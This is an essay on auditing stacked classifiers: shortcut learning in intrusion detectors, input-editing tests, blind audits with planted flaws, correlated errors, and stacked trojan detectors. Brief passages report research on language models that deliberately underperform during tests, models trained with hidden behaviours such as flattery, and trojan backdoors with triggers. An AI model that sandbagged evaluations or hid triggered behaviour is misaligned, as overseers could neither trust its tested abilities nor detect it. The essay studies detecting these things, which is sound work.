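AMI = (I(X; Y) − E[I]) / (max(H(X), H(Y)) − E[I])

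I(X; Y) measures how much the field reveals about the label, E[I] is the amount expected by chance, and H measures how unpredictable a variable is. An expert then examines the highest-scoring fields, which may be identifiers that leak the label, absolute values specific to a machine or session, or low-level fields that reflect the recording environment.

Wang and colleagues argue that any field a model uses as a shortcut must share information with the label, and should therefore rank highly. The pictures of stars and moons are a counterexample. If all four positions are equally common, knowing only that an object is on the left doesn't help identify it, and neither does knowing only that it is at the top. Each coordinate scores about zero, even though the two together identify every object. BiasSeeker can still find simple shortcuts with little effort, but it can't show whether a particular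 stack uses them.

### Four kinds of model with the same shortcut

People often stack different kinds of model, hoping they will make different mistakes. *In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that the models may still learn the same shortcut. The researchers trained boosted trees, a random forest and two neural networks of different designs to detect attempts to break into a website by guessing passwords. The training data came from a university campus and the test data from machines in several commercial clouds.

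All four models had an F1 score of 1.0 on the campus data, but between 0.56 and 0.66 on the cloud data. The trees Trustee produced for the four models were identical in their top sections, which relied almost entirely on the time-to-live field. Nearly all the machines that produced harmless campus traffic had the same value in this field, so the models treated other values as signs of an attack. SHAP and LIME also ranked the field first in all 100 cases that Beltiukov and colleagues checked.

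They then collected new data from a more varied set of machines. The cloud scores rose only to between 0.61 and 0.78, because all four models had switched to another shortcut, the amount of data the server initially offered to accept. For the third dataset, they made the attacks slower and the harmless traffic more varied, and the cloud scores rose to between 0.92 and 0.95. The scores on the campus data fell to between 0.88 and 0.97, so a developer who looked only at those would have thought the models had got worse.

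Deleting the time-to-live field from the original data was less effective. The cloud scores were then between 0.55 and 0.87, and the boosted trees did worse than before. Beltiukov and colleagues say they can't guarantee that no other shortcuts remain, even after the third round.

### Timestamps in a large intrusion dataset

Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, tested how much different models benefit from shortcuts. They used a public dataset of 3,617,388 flows, or summaries of connections, from a test network of internet-connected devices. The dataset contains harmless traffic, which was recorded first, and seven types of attack, each recorded in its own period. Across six of the seven types combined, 99.5% of the attack flows came from one machine.

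Roy and Minu trained four families of model: boosted trees (LightGBM), a random forest, a neural network and a linear model. They trained each family on four sets of features. One set contained only the 55 behavioural features, such as packet sizes and timings. Another added six timestamps to these. A third added ports and protocol details to the behavioural features, and the fourth also included the machines' addresses.

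They kept whole recording sessions out of training for the test, and repeated the experiment with three random divisions of the sessions. Their main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless traffic. These are the means and standard deviations, in percent:

| Features | LightGBM | Random forest | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, ports, protocol details and addresses | 88.36 ± 6.42 | 89.11 ± 6.49 | 88.66 ± 6.42 | 89.86 ± 6.42 |
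| The same without addresses | 88.07 ± 6.50 | 89.09 ± 6.48 | 88.65 ± 6.43 | 89.33 ± 6.45 |
| Behaviour only | 92.58 ± 8.18 | 92.59 ± 8.18 | 92.55 ± 8.18 | 90.62 ± 7.00 |
| Behaviour and timestamps | 99.28 ± 0.42 | 97.37 ± 1.17 | 84.07 ± 13.03 | 90.62 ± 7.00 |

With timestamps, LightGBM's score rose to 99.28%, while the linear model's stayed at 90.62%. A tree can test whether a flow started between two particular times, so it can pick out the period of each attack. A linear model gives time a single weight, so its output can only rise or fall steadily over time, which doesn't help much when the attacks are in scattered periods.

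There were only three runs, so the differences between the averages may be unreliable. LightGBM's gain of 6.7 points is smaller than the standard deviation of its score on behaviour alone. Three families had the same standard deviation on behaviour alone, 8.18, and almost the same mean, which suggests that the results varied mainly with which sessions were in the test set.

The results for individual attacks are stronger evidence. In ARP spoofing, an attacker tricks devices into sending their traffic through the attacker's machine. LightGBM detected 35.66% of these flows from behaviour alone, with a standard deviation of only 0.09. With timestamps, LightGBM detected 99.50%, the neural network 65.72% and the random forest 47.59%, while the linear model remained at about 35.5%. The models' ability to use this shortcut therefore varied a lot, even between the two tree-based models, LightGBM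 and the random forest.

Timestamps made the neural network worse overall. Its detection rate for denial-of-service attacks fell from 99.89% to 72.52%, with a standard deviation of 47.57. Two runs near 100% and one near 18% would produce those figures, so a single bad run probably accounts for most of the fall.

Testing on separate sessions didn't expose the timestamp shortcut, because sessions with the same type of attack came from the same period. When Roy and Minu divided the flows at random instead of by session, LightGBM's detection rate rose by as much as 14 points with the other feature sets. With timestamps it changed by less than half a point, because the model could already recognise the attack periods. Holding out whole attack campaigns would be a stricter test than holding out sessions.

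Removing shortcuts doesn't necessarily leave a good detector. In DNS beaconing, an infected device regularly contacts its controller through requests that look like ordinary web address lookups. Using behaviour alone, LightGBM, the random forest and the neural network all had macro-F1 scores of about 92.6%, but neither they nor the linear model detected a single beaconing flow. Only 1,611 of the dataset's 741,907 attack flows are beaconing, so missing them all barely affects the overall score.

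When ports, protocol details and addresses were added to the behavioural set, the three non-linear families each detected 27.78% of the beaconing. Roy and Minu attribute this to memorising the attacker's address. That is plausible, but the added ports and protocol details may also have contributed, and Roy and Minu don't report the beaconing result for the set that leaves out only addresses.

### How stacking can favour a shortcut

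Roy and Minu didn't build a stack, but their results suggest what would happen if someone combined these models and gave them timestamps. LightGBM would detect 99.5% of the ARP spoofing flows and the linear model about 35.5%, so LightGBM would be right and the linear model wrong on at least 64% of them. A meta-learner trained on such cases would learn to favor LightGBM when the two disagree. Its training data wouldn't show that LightGBM is using the date of the recording, so it would give the linear model less weight for not using that date. Out-of-fold predictions wouldn't help if the held-out flows came from the same periods as the training flows.

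This effect would be smaller for attacks that are easy to recognise from behaviour. LightGBM detects 99.94% of denial-of-service flows without timestamps, so a shortcut can hardly improve on that. Shortcuts help most with attacks that the behavioural features describe poorly. A stack also has the most room to improve on its components for those attacks, so an unusually large improvement there is a reason to check for a shortcut.

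Including different kinds of model helps only if at least one of them avoids the shortcut and the meta-learner gives it enough weight. A developer could refit the meta-learner on labelled traffic from another network, where the timestamp no longer predicts attacks. This might not take much data if the meta-learner is linear, because it would have few weights to fit. But new weights probably wouldn't have fixed a stack of the four password-guessing detectors that Beltiukov and colleagues first trained, since all four had learned to rely on the time-to-live field.

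## Testing the stack by changing its inputs, and testing the audit

An auditor can test an attribution by using it to predict what an edit will do. In the invented network monitor, if A simply adds the effects of its two inputs, giving the flagged case an ordinary timestamp should lower z from 1.6 to −2.3 and reverse the decision. The auditor writes down the prediction, makes the edit and runs the stack.

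A failed prediction can show that a classifier's inputs interact. Suppose A scored 0.4 instead of 0.3 on the flagged behaviour with the ordinary timestamp, and 0.9 instead of 0.8 on the ordinary behaviour with the flagged timestamp. Its Shapley values for behaviour and the timestamp would still be 0.1 and 0.6, but the edit would lower z only to −2.0 because of the interaction. The flag disappears either way, so an auditor who recorded only decisions would miss the interaction.

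Editing one connection doesn't show how general the effect is. To find out, the auditor can take many connections that the stack doesn't flag, give each a timestamp from an attack afternoon, and measure the share it now flags. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) calls this share the spurious score. In the paper's experiments, a model with a score above 0.85 counted as relying on the added signal, and one with a score below 0.1 as normal.

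Changing the inputs can expose a shortcut when attributions can't. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had it, and in a third, none did. Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in test images whichever set the network had learned from. But when the researchers made the watermark equally common on cats and dogs in the test images, the AUC of the network trained on the first set fell from 0.92 to 0.79, while that of the network trained on the second stayed at 0.89.

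The first network's AUC was 0.86 when no test image had a watermark, so removing the mark revealed less of the problem than putting it on images at random. Removal presumably shifted most scores in the same direction, which hardly affects their ranking, while random marks raised some cats' scores above some dogs'. An auditor of the network monitor should therefore test it with shuffled timestamps as well as a fixed one.

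### Groups of inputs and impossible cases

Editing one input at a time can fail when several inputs contain the same information. Roy and Minu's intrusion data had six timestamps per flow. If an auditor reset only the start time, a model could still get the date from the other five, and the new start time might fall after the flow's end time. Resetting all six avoids both problems, but doesn't show which timestamps mattered.

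*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) faced the same trade-off with text. It tested BERT and RoBERTa, two neural networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model rewrote examples to remove a suspicious cue, such as a negation, without changing the correct answer. A program checked that the cue was gone, and a second language model checked the meaning. If the rewrite made a network less confident in the label associated with the cue, *UNMASK* concluded that the network used the cue.

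BERT used nine of ten cues that predicted a label in the training data, and RoBERTa used six. One cue multiplied the odds of its label by ten, yet neither network used it, so a strong correlation in the data doesn't show that a model depends on it.

The rewrites had two weaknesses. When several cues occurred together, the language model removed them all, so the measured effect of one cue could include the effects of others. In a separate test on toxic comments, BERT appeared to use all ten cues when the rewrites removed cues together, but only nine when they targeted one cue at a time. The rewrites could also change the right answer. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 preserved it.

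*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to edit tables of numbers without creating implausible cases, such as retired children. The method first converts each input to a normal distribution, which keeps the edited values within the observed range. It then predicts one input from all the others and shuffles only the part that the prediction leaves unexplained. If a Gaussian copula, a standard model of correlation, describes the data, the edited cases follow the same distribution as the real ones.

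But realistic edits can hide a shortcut. A flow's end time almost determines its start time, so this method would barely change the start time, and a stack that relied heavily on it would seem unaffected. The method measures what an input adds beyond the other inputs. To test whether the stack uses the timestamp at all, the auditor needs an edit that breaks the correlation or changes all the correlated inputs together.

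### What a retrained stack would find instead

Editing the inputs tests the current stack, while retraining without the timestamp shows what the same training procedure would produce from the other inputs alone. In the running example, A uses the timestamp too, so discarding B would not be enough. The developer would also have to retrain A on behaviour alone, generate new out-of-fold predictions and refit the meta-learner.

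If the meta-learner is an ordinary linear regression, a formula in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) gives the weights after a component is gone:

new weight of k = old weight of k + dropped component's weight × γ_k

Here γ_k is the coefficient of k in a regression that predicts the dropped component's score from the remaining ones. If B's score is about 0.8a plus a constant, dropping B raises A's weight from 3 to 3 + 3 × 0.8 = 5.4. The refitted meta-learner recovers much of B's timestamp rule through A.

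If the retrained stack does as well as before on the test data, the original may still rely on the timestamp. If it does worse, it may have lost useful information or only a shortcut, and the auditor needs data from another source to find out which.

The components may also respond differently to the loss of an input. After Beltiukov and colleagues found that their four password-guessing detectors had switched to a second shortcut, they deleted the field it relied on and retrained the detectors. On cloud data, the F1 score of one neural network rose from 0.62 to 0.91 and that of the other from 0.78 to 0.89. The boosted trees fell from 0.61 to 0.58, and the random forest from 0.69 to 0.63.

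A related test leaves out data sources instead of inputs. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which concerns classifiers that detect malicious prompts, retrains a linear classifier without each dataset in turn and calculates how much of each feature's weight survives:

retention of j = min over i of (weight of j without dataset i / weight of j with all the data)

An auditor could apply this to a linear meta-learner by leaving out one attack campaign at a time and rebuilding the stack. If B's weight fell from 3 to 0.3 without one campaign, its retention would be 0.1, and an obvious possible explanation would be that B relied on that campaign's dates. However, if B relied on a shortcut present in every campaign, its retention could stay near 1. A low retention could also mean only that A and B are near-duplicates and the weight moved from B to A.

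### Cases on which the components disagree

Some useful tests don't require editing the inputs. On the flagged case, B gives 0.9 and C gives 0.1, so the timestamp suggests an attack but the behaviour doesn't. An auditor can sort real cases by the gap between these two scores and ask an analyst to investigate those with the largest gaps. Because these cases happened, they can't be impossible, as edited ones can. But they are unusual, so the stack's error rate on them doesn't estimate its overall error rate.

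To test whether the stack relies on timestamps, the auditor can compare the share of harmless connections the stack flags on attack afternoons with the share it flags at other times. Ravuru and Srivastava use a similar comparison to screen cues before rewriting anything. If the shares were 30% and 2%, reliance on the timestamp would be a plausible explanation, but harmless traffic might also have been busier on those afternoons. Editing the timestamps would help separate the two explanations. If the dataset contains no harmless traffic from the attack afternoons, the auditor cannot make this comparison and has to rely on edits or new data.

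### The order of an audit

These tests are easier to interpret in a fixed order:

1. Record the version of every model, the threshold, the preprocessing code, the inputs that each model receives, and the sources, dates and splits of the data. Reproduce the reported performance. If the figures don't match, the auditor may have the wrong models or data.
2. List the suspected shortcuts. For each, write down the edit that would expose it and how large an effect would count as a problem.
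3. Test the meta-learner alone by giving it different combinations of scores. Check whether it also receives any original inputs.
4. Test each component by editing its inputs, singly and in groups. A surrogate tree such as Trustee's can suggest where to look.
5. Make the same edits to the whole stack and compare the results with what steps 3 and 4 predict.
6. Retrain without the suspect inputs, and test the old and new stacks on data from elsewhere.

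Testing the meta-learner first can save work, because a component it ignores can't affect a decision. Step 5 can reveal undocumented connections. In the running example, the edited timestamp gives component scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so z should be −2.3. If the whole stack returned −1.0 instead, the timestamp would probably be reaching the meta-learner by another route.

### What each level of access allows

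Few outside auditors can carry out all six steps.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for any submitted case | Edit inputs, try new cases, fit a surrogate to the whole stack | Which component responded to an edit |
| Component scores as well | Test each component, find disagreements, estimate the meta-learner's formula | What the components would learn from other data |
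| All weights, code and training data | Retrain, check the out-of-fold predictions, search the data for shortcuts | How the stack performs in conditions that nobody has sampled |

An auditor who has the component scores and z can recover the running example's linear formula without seeing the weights. The formula has four unknown numbers, so four cases are enough if their scores vary independently.

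*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, the ability to see a system's outputs. One advantage of this access is that the results necessarily reflect how the system behaves. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors need more than black-box access.

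Access to the weights may add less to an audit than one would expect, at least for small models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained neural networks on simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage and planted a relationship in some of the datasets. They gave GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, a tool for running calculations on each network. GPT-6 Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarm in 21 runs on networks without one. It did as well when the tool gave only predictions as when it also gave the weights.

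Another experiment used a network trained on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65. The language model identified this group in all three runs where it had the network's weights and in all three where it didn't. The largest network in the experiments had 38,401 weights, so the finding may not extend to large models. In step 6, a stack's training data and code matter more than its weights, because retraining the stack requires both the data and the code.

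### Planting a flaw

If an audit finds nothing, the stack may be sound or the audit may be weak. To find out which is more likely, a separate team can copy the stack, plant a known flaw in some of the copies, and give them all to the auditors without saying which are flawed. The team should decide in advance what counts as finding the flaw, and report false alarms on the clean copies as well as successes.

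They also need to check that the classifier learned the flaw. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes classifiers trained on recordings in which a background sound accompanied the target sound. Some learned to rely on wind when identifying birds, for example. But the one trained on dogs with a clock in the background showed no sign of using the clock, so an auditor who reported no shortcut in it would have been right.

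An early test of explanation methods gave discouraging results. Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to X-rays and photographs of dogs, so that the added feature predicted one class. They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, and others saw only the predictions.

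People who had no warning about spurious signals gave flawed models a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds. The explanations made them less confident but didn't lead them to reject the models. Among people who were warned, only those using a method that tests for a named concept rejected the flawed models, with a median rating of 2. In separate tests, attributions often highlighted the hospital tag even when the model didn't rely on it.

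*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used a different measure and concluded, more favourably, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations. Auditors who can submit their own edited cases have a better chance of finding such correlations than the participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study, who judged explanations they were given.

### Blind audits in 2025 and 2026

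The most relevant recent test used ordinary tabular classifiers. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial, including logistic regressions, boosted trees and neural networks. They also made 24 flawed copies, each of which underestimated the risk for one group of patients, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or had an implausible jump in risk at some value of an input. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, using only their predictions.

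It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three misses were all on one model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws, but they knew what kinds to look for when they wrote it. The language model's instructions also named the three kinds of problem, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would find an unexpected one.

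The false alarms were a bigger problem. The language model listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, so an auditor who rejected every model with a reported problem would have rejected nearly all the clean ones. Of its checkable reports, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Many of the failed reports described real but small steps in tree-based models.

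A stricter rule, rejecting a model only if the first reported problem passes the test, would have worked much better. In 68 of the 72 runs on flawed models, the first reported problem was the planted flaw. On clean models, the first reported problem passed the test in only 6 of 24 runs. Counting each run separately, the stricter rule would have caught at least 94% of the flawed models and rejected 25% of the clean ones. This rule comes from looking at the results, so it would need a new test.

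Human auditors did worse against opponents who were trying to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a game about language models that hide their abilities during tests. One team prepared two models that deliberately underperformed and three harmless decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditing team classified one of the five correctly. It missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three decoys.

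With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the hidden abilities of both underperforming models, but sometimes improved the harmless ones too. Similarly, if a stack performs better on new data after someone retrains it without the timestamp, other effects of retraining may explain the improvement. It would be fairer to compare it with a stack retrained with the timestamp.

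How a flaw was planted also affects how easy it is to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could question each model, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which needed no access to the model's internals.

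Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained with the easiest combination of methods and 22.2% for those trained with the hardest. Both groups of models had the same 14 behaviours. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so these figures don't include a false-positive rate. An investigator that always made ten plausible guesses would not be penalised for the wrong ones.

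### From single models to stacks

None of these audits examined a stack. Liu and Yang's method needs only predictions, so it would work on a stack without modification, but its success rate might be lower. They planted flaws, most of them large, directly in the final log-odds, whereas a flaw in a stack's component affects the final log-odds only through the meta-learner.

Suppose someone plants a rule in C that raises its score by 0.3 for traffic to a particular port. Because C has a weight of 2, z rises by 0.6, and the decision changes only if z was between −0.6 and 0. An auditor who saw only decisions could easily miss the rule, but one who saw C's scores would probably find it. The rule would have no effect on most cases with the meta-learner that uses C only when A and B disagree.

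False alarms could also be more common. In the stroke study, the language model flagged an average of 1.5 problems per run on logistic regressions, 19.0 on boosted trees and 22.5 on another kind of model built from step functions. A stack with trees at both levels would probably have many small steps too, and the auditor would have to check which ones matter.

A test of a stack audit should therefore include flaws of several sizes, some planted in the data for one component, some in the output of one component, and some in the meta-learner. For a flaw planted in the data, the organisers need to confirm both that the component learned it and that it affects the meta-learner's final score. They also need to plant many flaws of each kind, because even if auditors find all of 24 independently planted flaws, their true success rate on flaws of that kind could still be as low as 88%, at 95% confidence.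 The rate could be much lower for kinds of flaw that nobody planted.

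## Whether agreement among the components is evidence

A and B both scored the flagged case 0.9. How much the second high score adds to the evidence of an attack depends on how often A and B are wrong about the same connections.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that every member has the same probability of choosing correctly, and that this probability is above one half. It also assumes that the members' errors are independent, so learning that one member is wrong about a case doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

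With three detectors, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three detectors are each right 80% of the time and err independently, all three are right with probability 0.512 and exactly two are right with probability 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the detectors always err together, the majority is right only 80% of the time, because the second and third detectors always give the same answer as the first.

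A majority vote can be less accurate than its members. Suppose three detectors are each wrong on two cases in ten, and each error is shared by exactly two of them. The six errors then fall on three cases, so the majority is right only 70% of the time, compared with 80% for each detector.

A unanimous verdict is stronger evidence when the detectors' errors are independent. Suppose half of all cases are attacks and each of three detectors is right 80% of the time on both attacks and harmless traffic. If all three flag a case, the probability of an attack is 98.5% when their errors are independent and 80% when they always err together.

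In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) argue that the judgments of jurors, and of many expert panels, aren't independent because everyone judges from the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, it misleads them all. They show that as such a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, rather than 1.

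In the network monitor, A and B both use the timestamp. If the timestamp indicates the right answer 80% of the time, a thousand classifiers that use nothing else can be right at most 80% of the time, however strongly they agree.

If a thousand components are copies of the same classifier, a majority vote counts that classifier a thousand times. A regression meta-learner fitted to out-of-fold predictions can avoid this because it weights each component's score by what it adds to the others. But it can only correct for overlap that appears in its training data. If two components make different mistakes on that data and the same mistakes in use, the weights will be wrong.

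In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) see a fundamental tension between the jury theorem's two assumptions, competence and independence. In an ensemble, training all the classifiers on the same good data makes each one more accurate but can also lead them to make the same mistakes.

### Counting effective votes

Suppose n detectors are each right with probability p, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a paper on ensembles of models that interpret images and text, uses the standard formula for the variance of the number of correct votes:

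np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Each vote contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of votes adds ρp(1 − p). For three detectors that are right 80% of the time, the variance is 0.48 if their errors are independent and 1.44 if they always err together. Dividing n by the expression in square brackets gives the effective number of votes:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this to nine language models from seven families. The models judged how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges amounted to 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

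The majority vote of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would almost never all have agreed on a wrong answer. The answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen. People had disagreed about many of the items, so some of the judges' errors may have been reasonable readings.

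Effective votes are a useful warning, but they measure variance, which doesn't determine how often a majority is right. In the example where errors come in pairs, ρ is only 0.375, yet the majority is wrong more often than when ρ is 1. An auditor who has labelled cases should count the majority's errors directly.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) counted shared errors among 15 language models answering multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting does not show which model is right on a given question.

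### Independently written programs

In N-version programming, people write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority output counts. Engineers once hoped that the versions' errors would be independent. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

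Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

If version i fails with probability p_i and failures are independent, the probability that none of the versions fails on an input is

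P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

If P₀ is the probability that no version fails on an input and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does, the probability of a coincident failure is 1 − P₀ − P₁. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data, versions that failed independently would have about 127 coincident failures in a million inputs. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, which is 100 standard deviations higher. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

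The students hadn't copied each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, leading people who work separately to make the same mistakes there.

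They concluded that voting may be less reliable than the assumption of independence implies, not that it is useless. They also warned that their result came from a single application.

Testing can't establish that versions of extremely reliable software fail independently, as Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two versions each fail once in a million runs, independent failures would coincide once in a trillion runs. Nobody can run enough tests to distinguish that rate from once in a billion.

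In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents used 23 language models and wrote in three programming languages, and 48 of their 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. If the programs had failed independently, the researchers would have expected 115 coincident failures in a million inputs, but they observed 429. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

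Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three, taken over all 17,296 possible trios. But one program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for 218 of the 387, and a vote easily suppresses a single bad program. The worst trios still failed 419 times. Voting removed errors peculiar to one program but not those that several programs shared.

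### Shared truth and shared error

None of this means that agreement is a bad sign. Perfect detectors always agree. Suppose half of all cases are attacks, and two detectors are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ on both attacks and harmless traffic. If their errors are independent, the correlation between their flags is

(2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

If two classes are equally common and two detectors make independent errors at the same rate on each class, the correlation between their outputs is 0.36 when both are right 80% of the time. It rises to 0.81 when both are right 95% of the time. So a high correlation between outputs may only mean that both detectors are usually right. To measure shared error, the auditor has to compare each detector's outputs with the labels and correlate the mistakes.

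Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models are wrong together:

e₁e₂ + ρ√[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)]

Here e₁ and e₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model is wrong on 20% of cases, both are wrong on 4% of cases when ρ is 0, 8.8% when ρ is 0.3 and 20% when ρ is 1. Lower error rates also make shared errors less common, so pairing a model with one whose errors are less correlated with its own may not help if that second model is less accurate.

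Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit from diversity when they tested pairs of language models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

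They also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. The auditor shows both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and the check finds nothing. The check would also be hard to use on a network monitor, because connections don't come in pairs where exactly one must be an attack.

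### Stacking trojan detectors

A trojan is hidden behaviour that someone plants in an AI model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a small coloured shape on a traffic sign might make an image classifier misread the sign. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI in which teams competed to detect trojans. A detector examines a whole AI model and gives the probability that it contains a trojan.

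The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two studies that stacked these detectors as base classifiers. Each case the detectors classified was an AI model.

The organisers created a collection of models for each round of the competition and divided it into training, test and holdout sets. Teams developed their detectors on the training set, and a server scored the detectors on the test set for a public leaderboard. The teams had no access to the holdout set.

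The first study covered nine rounds and used every submission with a cross-entropy loss below 0.44 on the test set. Answering 0.5 every time would give a loss of 0.69. Each submission counted as a separate detector, so a stack could contain many versions of one team's work. The researchers fitted two kinds of meta-learner to the detectors' recorded confidences, without rerunning the detectors.

One was LASSO, a linear regression that chooses its weights to minimise

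Σ(y − prediction)² + λΣ|β_k|

Here y is 1 for a model with a trojan and 0 for a clean one, and β_k is the weight of detector k. The λ term drops some detectors by setting their weights to zero. The other meta-learner used principal component analysis to combine the confidences into fewer scores, then fitted a support vector machine (SVM) regression, which ignores errors below a set size. Both stacks reported a trojan when their output was above 0.5.

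Reese and colleagues use Condorcet's theorem to explain why stacking detectors should work. They expect that with enough detectors, the stack will find trojans with a probability "that approaches one". They mention the theorem's assumption that the detectors are independent but don't test it, and it can hardly hold for successive versions of the same detector. Without independence, the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply, though a regression can still be useful.

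### Results in nine rounds

These are the losses of the two stacks and of the best single detector on each set:

| Round | Task of the examined models | Detectors | Test: best single | Test: LASSO | Test: SVM | Holdout: best single | Holdout: LASSO | Holdout: SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traffic signs | 5 | 0.303 | 0.274 | 0.189 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2 | Traffic signs | 12 | 0.324 | 0.267 | 0.266 | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
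| 3 | Traffic signs | 17 | 0.299 | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4 | Traffic signs | 10 | 0.322 | 0.212 | 0.156 | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5 | Sentiment of reviews | 20 | 0.252 | 0.161 | 0.087 | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| 6 | Sentiment of reviews | 7 | 0.255 | 0.166 | 0.240 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7 | Names in text | 14 | 0.297 | 0.226 | 0.180 | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
| 8 | Question answering | 7 | 0.307 | 0.253 | 0.334 | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
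| 9 | Three language tasks | 13 | 0.326 | 0.330 | 0.304 | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

A stack had the lowest loss on the test set in all nine rounds. This is weak evidence, because the meta-learners almost certainly learned from the same test models. The second study explicitly used the test models to train its meta-learner and the holdout models to evaluate it. The first study's account is less explicit, but its conclusion that the stacks "show promise with training data" fits only the test results.

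The base scores didn't have this problem. The detectors had learned from the training set, so their confidences on the test models served the same purpose as out-of-fold predictions. Teams could have tuned their detectors to the leaderboard, but a separate analysis of round 4 found that detectors did about as well on the holdout models as on the test models.

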